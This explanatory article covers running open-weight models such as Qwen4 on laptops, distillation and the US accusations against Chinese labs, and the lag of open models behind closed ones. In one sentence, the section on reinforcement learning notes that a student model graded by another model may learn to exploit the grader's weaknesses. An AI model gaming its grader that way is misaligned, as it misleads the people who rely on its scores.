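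Measured speeds are well below the ceiling. RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026), a collection of speed tests mostly from users, records 105.8 tokens a second for a 6-bit version of Qwen4 on an M4 Max. With 3.8 billion active parameters at 6 bits, the computer reads 2.85 GB per token, so the test reached about 55% of the ceiling of 192 tokens a second. The computer also spends time on arithmetic, on choosing experts, whose weights are scattered around the memory, and on reading the cache, which takes longer as the text grows. RigBase lists Qwen3.6 on Apple's M6 chip at 72 tokens a second, falling to 57 once the text reaches about 32,000 tokens.

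The computer must also read the user's prompt before it starts to answer. It can process many prompt tokens together, so this delay depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory speed. In RigBase's data, an M5 Pro with 64 GB read a prompt at 1,724 tokens a second. At that rate, a coding agent that loaded 100,000 tokens of program files would take about a minute to begin its answer. It could then cache those files and read only the new text at each later step.

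### How Qwen4 keeps its working memory small

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation and the cache both grow as the text gets longer. To reduce this growth, three out of every four layers in Qwen4 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each token. The summary stays the same size however long the text gets, so it can't hold every detail.

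The fourth layer can recover the details. It keeps a key and a value for every token but uses only some of them at a time. According to PyTorchKR's account, a small indexer puts the tokens into groups of four, scores each group for relevance, and selects at most 512 groups, or 2,048 tokens. The layer then applies ordinary attention to those tokens. In a text of a million tokens, the most Qwen4 supports, they make up at most about 0.2% of the text.

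Only 10 of the 40 layers therefore have a cache that grows. If the hypothetical model from earlier used the same design, its cache for 262,144 tokens would shrink from 43 GB to about 11 GB. Qwen3.6 also has layers with a fixed-size memory. RigBase lists a 6-bit version running on a 64 GB machine, where peak memory use ranges only from 32.6 to 36.9 GB for texts of 8,000 to 195,000 tokens. 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese report on Qwen4's release, describes a user with two consumer graphics cards who still got 84.8 tokens a second with 200,000 tokens of text.

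### The parameters that the name leaves out

Qwen4's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters rather than 35 billion because the total includes a 20-billion-parameter lookup table and a 2-billion-parameter module that predicts upcoming tokens.

The lookup table, called an n-gram embedding, stores a list of numbers for each of many common pairs and triples of tokens. When the model reads a phrase such as "New York", it can fetch the stored numbers instead of using its experts to work out what the two words mean together. Developers find this attractive because, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), each added expert helps less than the one before and the extra data traffic slows training, while a lookup takes the same amount of computation however large the table grows.

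The model also reads very little of the table for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger Alibaba model with the same design, has a table of about 20 million entries containing 51 billion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis. Each entry holds about 2,550 numbers, so two entries at 4 bits per number take up about 2.5 KB, compared with more than a gigabyte of ordinary weights. The table can therefore stay on a laptop's solid-state drive (SSD) without slowing the model much.

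InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* tested this on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Qwen4 generated 126.6 tokens a second with the table in the computer's main memory and 123.5 with it on the SSD. Only a more compressed version of the model would fit on the card alongside the table, and putting the table there slowed that version from 138.8 tokens a second to 2.25. Qwen4 is more capable than Qwen3.6, but even with the table off the card, it ran at 73% of Qwen3.6's speed on the same hardware.

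With the table on the SSD, these are the memory needs that Unsloth gives for its versions of Qwen4, next to the result of the simple sum:

| Bits per parameter | 35 billion × bits ÷ 8 | Unsloth's versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 GB | 9.8–10.8 GB |
| 2 | 8.8 GB | 11.9–16.1 GB |
| 3 | 13.1 GB | 17.2–19.4 GB |
| 4 | 17.5 GB | 20.5–24.7 GB |
| 5 | 21.9 GB | 25.9–27.8 GB |
| 6 | 26.3 GB | 29.2–30.5 GB |
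| 8 | 35.0 GB | 40.5 GB |

The 1-bit versions average over 2 bits per parameter, so they are more than twice their calculated size. The table file adds 11.5 GB on the SSD for most versions and about 22 GB for the 8-bit one. All these figures exclude the cache. The studies of rounding losses mostly tested Qwen3 models, so they are only a rough guide to the losses in each version of Qwen4.

### Guessing several tokens at once

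The 2-billion-parameter module lets Qwen4 use speculative decoding, which can produce more than one token each time the computer reads the weights. vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for running models, describes the process as drafting and verifying. A small, fast component predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them together, accepts the ones before the first error, and supplies the correct token at that point. The main model still determines every token, so the quality of the answer stays the same.

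Suppose the small component guesses three tokens ahead and each guess has an 80% chance of being right if the ones before it were right. Each check then yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 2.95, tokens. At a 50% chance, the average falls to about 1.9. Guessing is easiest in predictable text such as program code.

The real gain is smaller, partly because making and checking the guesses takes time. In mixture-of-experts models, four tokens may also need four different sets of experts, so the computer has to read more weights for each check. On an M5 Max with 64 GB, RigBase's best results for Qwen4 were 166.8 tokens a second with speculative decoding and 123.9 without, a gain of 35%. On InsiderLLM's RTX 3090, speculative decoding made Qwen4 2 to 18% slower. Results in vLLM's tests on data-centre chips also varied with the model, the task and the number of tokens guessed, so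 users need to test speculative decoding on their own machines.

### How long a reasoned answer takes

A 500-token reply takes 11 seconds at 44 tokens a second, and most people read more slowly than that. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens, most of them intermediate steps, and the user has to wait for nearly all of them before the answer begins. RigBase's best early results for Qwen4 on Apple's laptop-class chips give these waiting times:

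| Chip and memory | Version | Tokens per second | Time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Max, 64 GB | 4-bit, speculative decoding | 166.8 | 1 minute |
| M4 Max, 128 GB | 6-bit | 105.8 | 1 min 35 s |
| M5 Pro, 48 GB | 4-bit, speculative decoding | 85.5 | 1 min 57 s |
| M1 Max, 64 GB | 4-bit, speculative decoding | 78.3 | 2 min 8 s |
| M4, 32 GB | 3-bit | 44.4 | 3 min 45 s |
| M5, 32 GB | 4-bit, speculative decoding | 20.9 | 8 minutes |
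| M3, 24 GB | 3-bit, speculative decoding | 4.4 | 38 minutes |

These numbers come from the first days after release and from users with different settings. The M5 has faster memory than the M4, so its lower speed probably reflects the software or the version of the model. Results also vary widely on the same chip. Unsloth's own test on an M5 Max MacBook Pro gave 75 tokens a second, less than half the best M5 Max result. Apple also uses most of these chips in desktop computers, and RigBase often can't tell which kind of machine a user had.

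A wait of a minute or two is tolerable for a hard question, especially if the user does something else in the meantime, but long tasks are more of a problem. At 85.5 tokens a second, the full 262,144 tokens of reasoning would take 51 minutes, and a coding agent may need many rounds of reasoning to finish a job. Users can set Qwen4 to reason less, but Unsloth warns that on such tasks this can lead to more failures and retries, which may take longer overall.

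### What fits in 16, 32, 64 and 128 GB

A laptop can't give all its memory to a model. The operating system and other programs need several gigabytes, the cache needs additional memory, and on a Mac the system by default limits how much of the shared memory the graphics processor can use. These limits explain why Unsloth and Owen seem to disagree about 24 GB machines. Unsloth suggests a small 4-bit version of Qwen4 for them, while Owen thinks Qwen3.6, at 20.4 GB, is too big for a 24 GB Mac. Unlike a Mac with 24 GB in total, a separate 24 GB graphics card can use nearly all its memory for the model.

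A laptop with 16 GB of memory easily fits models of about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, which take 4 to 5 GB. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model designed for machines with at least 16 GB, takes 12.1 GB and leaves little room for anything else. Qwen4 fits only at 1 bit or the lower end of 2 bits, where reasoning models tend to lose the most quality. For Macs with 24 GB, Owen recommends Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which takes about 15 GB.

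**32 GB** is the first memory tier where Qwen4 runs comfortably at 4 bits, with several gigabytes left for the cache. Qwen3.6 peaked at 21 GB in the M6 test. Laptops with 32 GB can also run dense models such as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, but much more slowly.

A laptop with 64 GB of memory can run the same models as one with less memory, but with less rounding and much longer texts. Qwen4 takes about 30 GB at 6 bits and 40.5 GB at 8 bits, where researchers have found little or no loss. The laptop could instead run a 4-bit model with roughly 80 billion parameters.

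With 128 GB of memory, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next becomes practical, and it scores higher than Qwen4-35B-A3B on a combined index of tests. It has 6 billion active parameters, so it can generate at most about 182 tokens a second on an M4 Max at 4 bits. LMSYS (2026), which helps develop software for running models, counts 125 billion total parameters plus a lookup table of 51 billion, while vLLM's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* includes the table in the 125 billion. Even on the larger count, the model fits, needing about 63 GB at 4 bits with the table on the SSD or 88 GB with it in memory.

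The strongest open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark Open, still need a server. Even rounded to 1 bit per parameter, Kimi's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 350 GB of memory. A laptop could keep the weights on its SSD and read only the active ones for each token, but at 4 bits Kimi's 104 billion active parameters come to 52 GB. A fast laptop SSD reads about 7 GB a second, so each token would take about seven seconds, and a 10,000-token answer would take more than 20 hours.

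## How small models learn from large ones

The strongest models are too big to run on a laptop, but a small model can learn some of their skills by training on their output. In this method, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. A company can also use distillation to train its own large model on a competitor's answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

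### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token. At each point in a training text, the computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ q(a) × log p(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split this loss into two parts. One is the teacher's own uncertainty, which doesn't change as the student trains. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(a) × log(q(a) ÷ p(a)), which falls to zero when the two lists match.

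Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The divergence is 0.37 (using natural logarithms), and training reduces it mostly by moving the student's probability from Sydney to Canberra. Ordinary text would contain only the right answer, but the teacher's probabilities also show how plausible each wrong answer is, so the student learns more from each token.

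The student needs the teacher's probabilities for thousands of possible tokens at every position. Companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide these, so in practice the developer has to run the teacher, which requires its weights. The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens.

### Learning from the teacher's written answers

A simpler method is to have the teacher answer a large set of questions and train the student to reproduce the answers, including any reasoning. The loss is the same, except that q is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all the others. The student gets less information from each token, but the developer needs only the teacher's answers, so the teacher can be a closed model.

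DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it released R1 in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on them, without reinforcement learning. The table compares these six models with R1 and GPT-4o, a leading closed model that didn't reason before answering. It covers the AIME and MATH-500 mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

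| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher, 671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
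| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The 14-billion-parameter student takes up about 7 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a 16 GB laptop. At full precision, it solved seven times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for an earlier Qwen model of the same size that Alibaba had trained for mathematics but not for long reasoning.

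Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the 800,000 samples came to about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek describes training the students by ordinary fine-tuning on text, not on R1's full probabilities as the essay says, so any company that could buy a teacher's answers and see its reasoning could have done the same.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student model trained on finished answers learns only from the steps its teacher took. When the student makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, so more mistakes are likely to follow. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 theoretical result that, in the worst case, the harm from small copying errors grows with the square of the text's length. Quadrupling the length of a chain of reasoning could therefore multiply the harm by sixteen.

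On-policy distillation reduces this problem by training the student on its own attempts. The student answers a question, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. Each token's score is log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). If the student writes a wrong number to which it gave a 60% probability and the teacher gave 3%, the score is −3.0, and training makes the student less likely to write that number there. A negative score doesn't show which token would have been better, so many versions also use the teacher's probabilities for other tokens.

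The developer has to run the teacher on each new attempt, which takes extra hardware and normally requires the teacher's weights. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a paper on a small model for school mathematics, estimates that using R1 as the teacher would take at least one data-centre server in addition to the chips that train the student.

A company that can see only a closed teacher model's answers has to use weaker substitutes. For example, it can compare the teacher's answers with the student's, turn the differences into a list of criteria, and reward the student for meeting them. It can also train another model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student when that model classifies its answers as the teacher's. In both cases the student gets one score for the whole answer instead of one for each token.

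According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first learned from larger models' answers. In the second stage, called on-policy distillation, they wrote their own answers, and training brought their token probabilities closer to those of a Qwen3 model with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Alibaba used both stages for five dense models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an ancestor of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

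After learning from written answers, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of one data-centre chip). Using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning would have cost about $36,000 and on-policy distillation $3,600. These figures leave out the cost of training the teacher, so the saving applies to a company that already has one.

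Even smaller models can improve a lot this way. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from one with 4 billion, and its math score rose from 11.7% to 30.1% in 250 training steps. Two thirds of that gain came in the first 50 steps.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can do without a teacher if developers have problems with checkable answers. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward. The computer then calculates

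advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

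DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way without giving it any written examples of reasoning, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model raised its score from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps, using fewer than 4,000 problems.

Reinforcement learning gives the model only one number to learn from per attempt, however long the attempt is. On-policy distillation gives one for every token, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as the reason distillation needs so much less computing. But reinforcement learning rewards any method that reaches the right answer, including methods no teacher would have used, so it can produce abilities that no existing model has.

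The evidence is mixed on whether small models learn better through reinforcement learning or by copying a larger model. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, partly because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 72.6% for a model of the same size trained to copy R1.

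*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite, that reinforcement learning did better in mathematics for models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and for one of 32 billion. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the training problems. One reinforcement learning recipe did less well at 32 billion parameters, possibly because it used the same questions as for the much smaller models. The team behind Confucius3-Math used only reinforcement learning, which cost about $26,000.

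Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to check answers. A program can test code or check a numerical answer, but nobody has an equally dependable test for good writing. When another model grades the answers, the student may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Distillation avoids this problem because it can pass on any skill the teacher has.

### What a student cannot learn from its teacher

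Small students have trouble storing knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, it scored 28 points lower, at 33.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The largest student, the Llama model, did better than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA Diamond but worse on AIME. A likely reason is that a method such as factoring an equation helps with many problems, while each rare fact has to be stored separately. Even R1 answered only 30.1% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

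Epoch AI's essay notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. According to the essay, it would be surprising if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. Qwen4-35B-A3B is nearly a hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Gains seem to carry over to new problems of the same kind. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that predated OpenAI's o1, so the model could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it scored 14.4 points higher than the ordinary version on the 2024 AIME problems and 13.5 points higher on the 2025 problems.

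It's less clear how far gains carry over to other subjects. Epoch AI estimated that a model would need at least hundreds of times more pre-training computing to match the R1 students' MATH scores without distillation, but only several times more to match their GPQA scores. Developers may also choose training questions that resemble well-known tests, so that a student's scores overstate its general ability. Song and Zheng cite earlier research in which students copied a teacher's style closely but remained less competent.

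A student can outperform its teacher, but this is easier when the two are about the same size. In experiments that Song and Zheng describe, students trained with both distillation and rewards for correct answers beat their teachers' reported scores if they were the same size as the teacher or had several specialist teachers. A smaller student remained below its teacher. A student can also learn from a weaker teacher. One method measures how a small model's probabilities differ from those of a weaker small model, and trains a larger model to shift its own probabilities in the same direction.

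For a student of a given size with a given amount of training data, stronger teachers produce better students up to a point, and then worse ones. Song and Zheng also report that, in mathematics, a teacher model becomes less accurate as it continues longer stretches of a student's text, including the student's errors.

### Whether rivals can copy a frontier lab cheaply

A large model's answers cost little. At $25 per million output tokens, a dataset as large as DeepSeek's would cost about $100,000. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates at perhaps 100 billion tokens. At the same price, that many tokens would cost at most $2.5 million, less than half the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

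But a rival also needs a capable model to train on the answers. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. The 4 billion tokens of samples from R1 are about 0.03% of that. They can improve how a model uses what it has already learned, but they can't replace most of its training.

In an essay, Epoch AI asks whether companies with a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power can keep up. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Smaller companies have a harder time inventing better methods because testing new ideas also takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Google made many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. Smaller companies can copy the leaders' ideas, as several labs did within months of o1, but a new training run may take three months, during which the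 leaders move on. The leaders can also copy useful ideas from open models.

The author considers distillation the most promising of these options and estimates that it reduces a tenfold gap in computing severalfold but probably doesn't close it. A company that copies a teacher model still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning for tasks that require trial and error, and a frontier lab can keep its best model private. The author calls the evidence patchy and the estimate a weak guess.

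According to the essay, US export controls on chips will probably keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. The gap could widen if frontier labs use their best models to speed up their own research.

A rival can limit what a lab charges without catching up to it. Staying about four months behind, the recent average for open-weight models, may be enough if copying keeps the rival's costs low.

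### The accusations against Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring this data.

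According to the advisory, Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies describe companies sharing premium subscriptions among many developers and using grey-market proxy services to get around the labs' regional restrictions.

Some details of the advisory are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out in the second half of 2025. R1 had been public since January 2025, so the list makes more sense for later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

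In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately use synthetic data to pre-train V3, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on the output of a rival's model without ever querying that model.

China rejected the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026).

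Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. The Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models.

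The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. The US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason those models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents support the claim that Chinese researchers often train on American models' answers, but published papers contain little evidence of how much the strongest Chinese models gained from it. Epoch AI's estimate fits the "one factor" view better. Distillation may save a company much of its computing costs, but it still has to build a strong model and do its own reinforcement learning.

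### What labs do to prevent copying

Distillation is generally legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the companies' models to build competing ones. The labs also try to make copying harder. Since o1, OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning of its closed reasoning models, which is the most useful part of the text for training a student model. The US agencies recommend that labs look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Altering answers would also give worse results to honest customers whom a lab suspected by mistake.

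Rivals have ways around these defences. According to the advisory, Chinese companies spread their requests over many services, switch automatically when a lab blocks one, and check the answers for signs of tampering. Google has complained that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts, Fast Company Middle East reported. On altered answers, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that protections against distillation fail once a rival trains the student further with reinforcement learning.

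The most reliable defence is to withhold the strongest model or sell it only to selected customers, but the lab then gives up some of the revenue it trained the model to earn.

Makers of laptop models can use large open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro as teachers, subject to their licences, so they don't need access to a closed lab. Because the weights of these open models are public, developers can use on-policy distillation. A closed lab may slow the copying of its own models into large open ones, but it can't control how developers then use those open models to train small ones.

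## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, the best open model of any size was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. The best model for a 32 GB laptop was further behind, probably by six to ten months.

### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between the release of an open model's weights and the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on Raschka's scale, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no other open model had scored higher, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

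Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro since October, and counting from then would shorten the lag to between 30 and 60 days. Raschka's starting date suits a question about prices, because other companies can't host a model and undercut its developer until they have the weights.

The lag is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, so it can't show how long open models will take to match today's closed models. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows when an open model will reach that score.

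Comparing models over several years takes more work, because old and new models have seldom taken the same tests. Once most models get nearly everything right on a test, developers stop using it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) deals with this by placing the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale. In the simplest version of the method,

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

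Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0. A 2024 model scores 88% on it, giving it a capability of 2, and a 2025 model scores 95%, giving it a capability of 3. The 2025 model scores only 27% on a new test, so the new test must have a difficulty of 4. A 2026 model that has taken only the new test and scores 73% then has a capability of 5. The 2024 and 2026 models have no test in common, but because the 2025 model took both tests, we can calculate that the other two are three points apart.

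Raschka's numbers use the scale of the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates using item response theory, as its *AI Trends* explains. Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) works on the same principle.

New results can shift old scores on such a scale. In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 144 and GPT-5 has 150. In Epoch's 2026 table, GPT-5 still has 150 but o3 has 147, so the gap between them halved although neither model had changed.

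### The best open models of any size

Raschka's lags for five well-known open models, on the day each developer released the weights, are:

| Open model | Weights released | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | mid-2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days |
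| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo, the strongest American open model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level on 9 June, so Ergo was 177 days behind as of 3 December. A company that refuses to use Chinese models has to accept a lag almost twice as long as Kimi's.

Release-day figures show the lag of open models at its smallest, because the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If developers released a new leading open model every 60 days, and each was 64 days behind closed models on release, the lag would climb to 124 days just before each new release and average 94 days.

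In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months, or 7 ECI points. Its later average of about four months, or 8 points, dates from the end of May 2026, so it covers only the first five months of that year. Some models were further behind than the average. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

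Lags are longer in some specialized fields. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute treats this longer test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

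CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind on an index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

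The longest recent estimates of the lag come from private tests, whose questions the testers keep secret. A 2026 comparison of 17 tests set score thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

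### Why the estimates differ

Public tests tend to make open models look better than they are. The test questions are on the internet and can end up in a model's training data, and, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, developers can train on tasks that closely resemble them. Closed labs can do this too, but they probably focus less on test scores. If that explains why open models trail by more on private tests, their lag on customers' work may be closer to the lag on private tests than on public ones, or even longer, since private tests also favour tasks with checkable answers.

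Private tests, by contrast, have faults that make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid sending them to a Chinese developer and run the open model through another hosting company, which sometimes sets the model up badly and lowers its scores. Some closed labs have also seen part of the private material. OpenAI, for example, has had access to some of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's advanced mathematics test. The first model to cross a threshold has often been lucky, and closed models get more chances at a lucky score because most tests include more of them. The true lag on unfamiliar questions therefore probably lies between the public and private estimates.

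The difficulty of a test affects the measured gap as much as its secrecy does, because easy questions that both models answer correctly don't show the difference between them. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on the company's Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 scored 60. This index, which is separate from the Progress Index, is a weighted average of current tests that the company replaces every few months as models improve. In June, Artificial Analysis moved to a harder set, and the same two models' scores fell to 43 and 55. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12 in less than seven weeks.

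A month later the gap looked small again. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis placed three points behind Claude Fable 5. A reader who saw only the June figure would have had a very different idea of the labs' lead from one who saw only the July figure. For this reason, Raschka warns against comparing scores from different versions of the index, and he lists the weights of its current tests. Coding makes up a quarter of the total, and Lambert expects open models to stay closest in that field. Artificial Analysis has taken some steps against tuning models to its tests, such as adding an office automation test with secret questions in version 4.3, introduced in September.

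These estimates leave out models that labs have trained but not yet released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing it to the public as Fable 5. If Fable 5.1 was held back as long, Anthropic already had the ability that Kimi now matches by nearly seven months before 3 December. Open developers also hold models back, though probably for less time.

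The public release date is the one that matters for prices, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. Unreleased models matter more for whether the labs can stay ahead, because a lab with a better model in reserve can release it sooner when an open-weight rival gets close.

### Whether the gap is closing

Estimates of the gap in 2024 vary too much to establish a trend. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 71 days to match a closed model released on 13 May 2024, the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cloutier and colleagues combined four tests from that period and scored Llama well below GPT-4o, at 86 points against 95.5. In their figures, open models roughly matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release, when DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1.

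*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the widest gap. It applies the June 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to every model since 2023, then calculates the gap for the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat all earlier open ones. V3 matches Claude 3 Opus, a model 9.8 months older. But the index uses tests hard enough for 2026, so the earliest models score near the bottom, where small differences in score can change the estimated gap by months.

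Estimates for the period since the start of 2025 are more consistent, but analysts still disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. On yaroslavvb's measure, the lag shrank from 9.8 months at V3's release to between 2 and 3.5 months in the first half of 2026. In the comparison of 17 tests, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since then.

Much of this disagreement comes from where each trend starts. V3 came out in December 2024 and didn't reason before answering. R1 followed less than four weeks later and reached the level of OpenAI's o1-preview a little over four months after o1-preview's release. A trend that begins with V3 therefore starts from a much wider gap than one that begins with R1.

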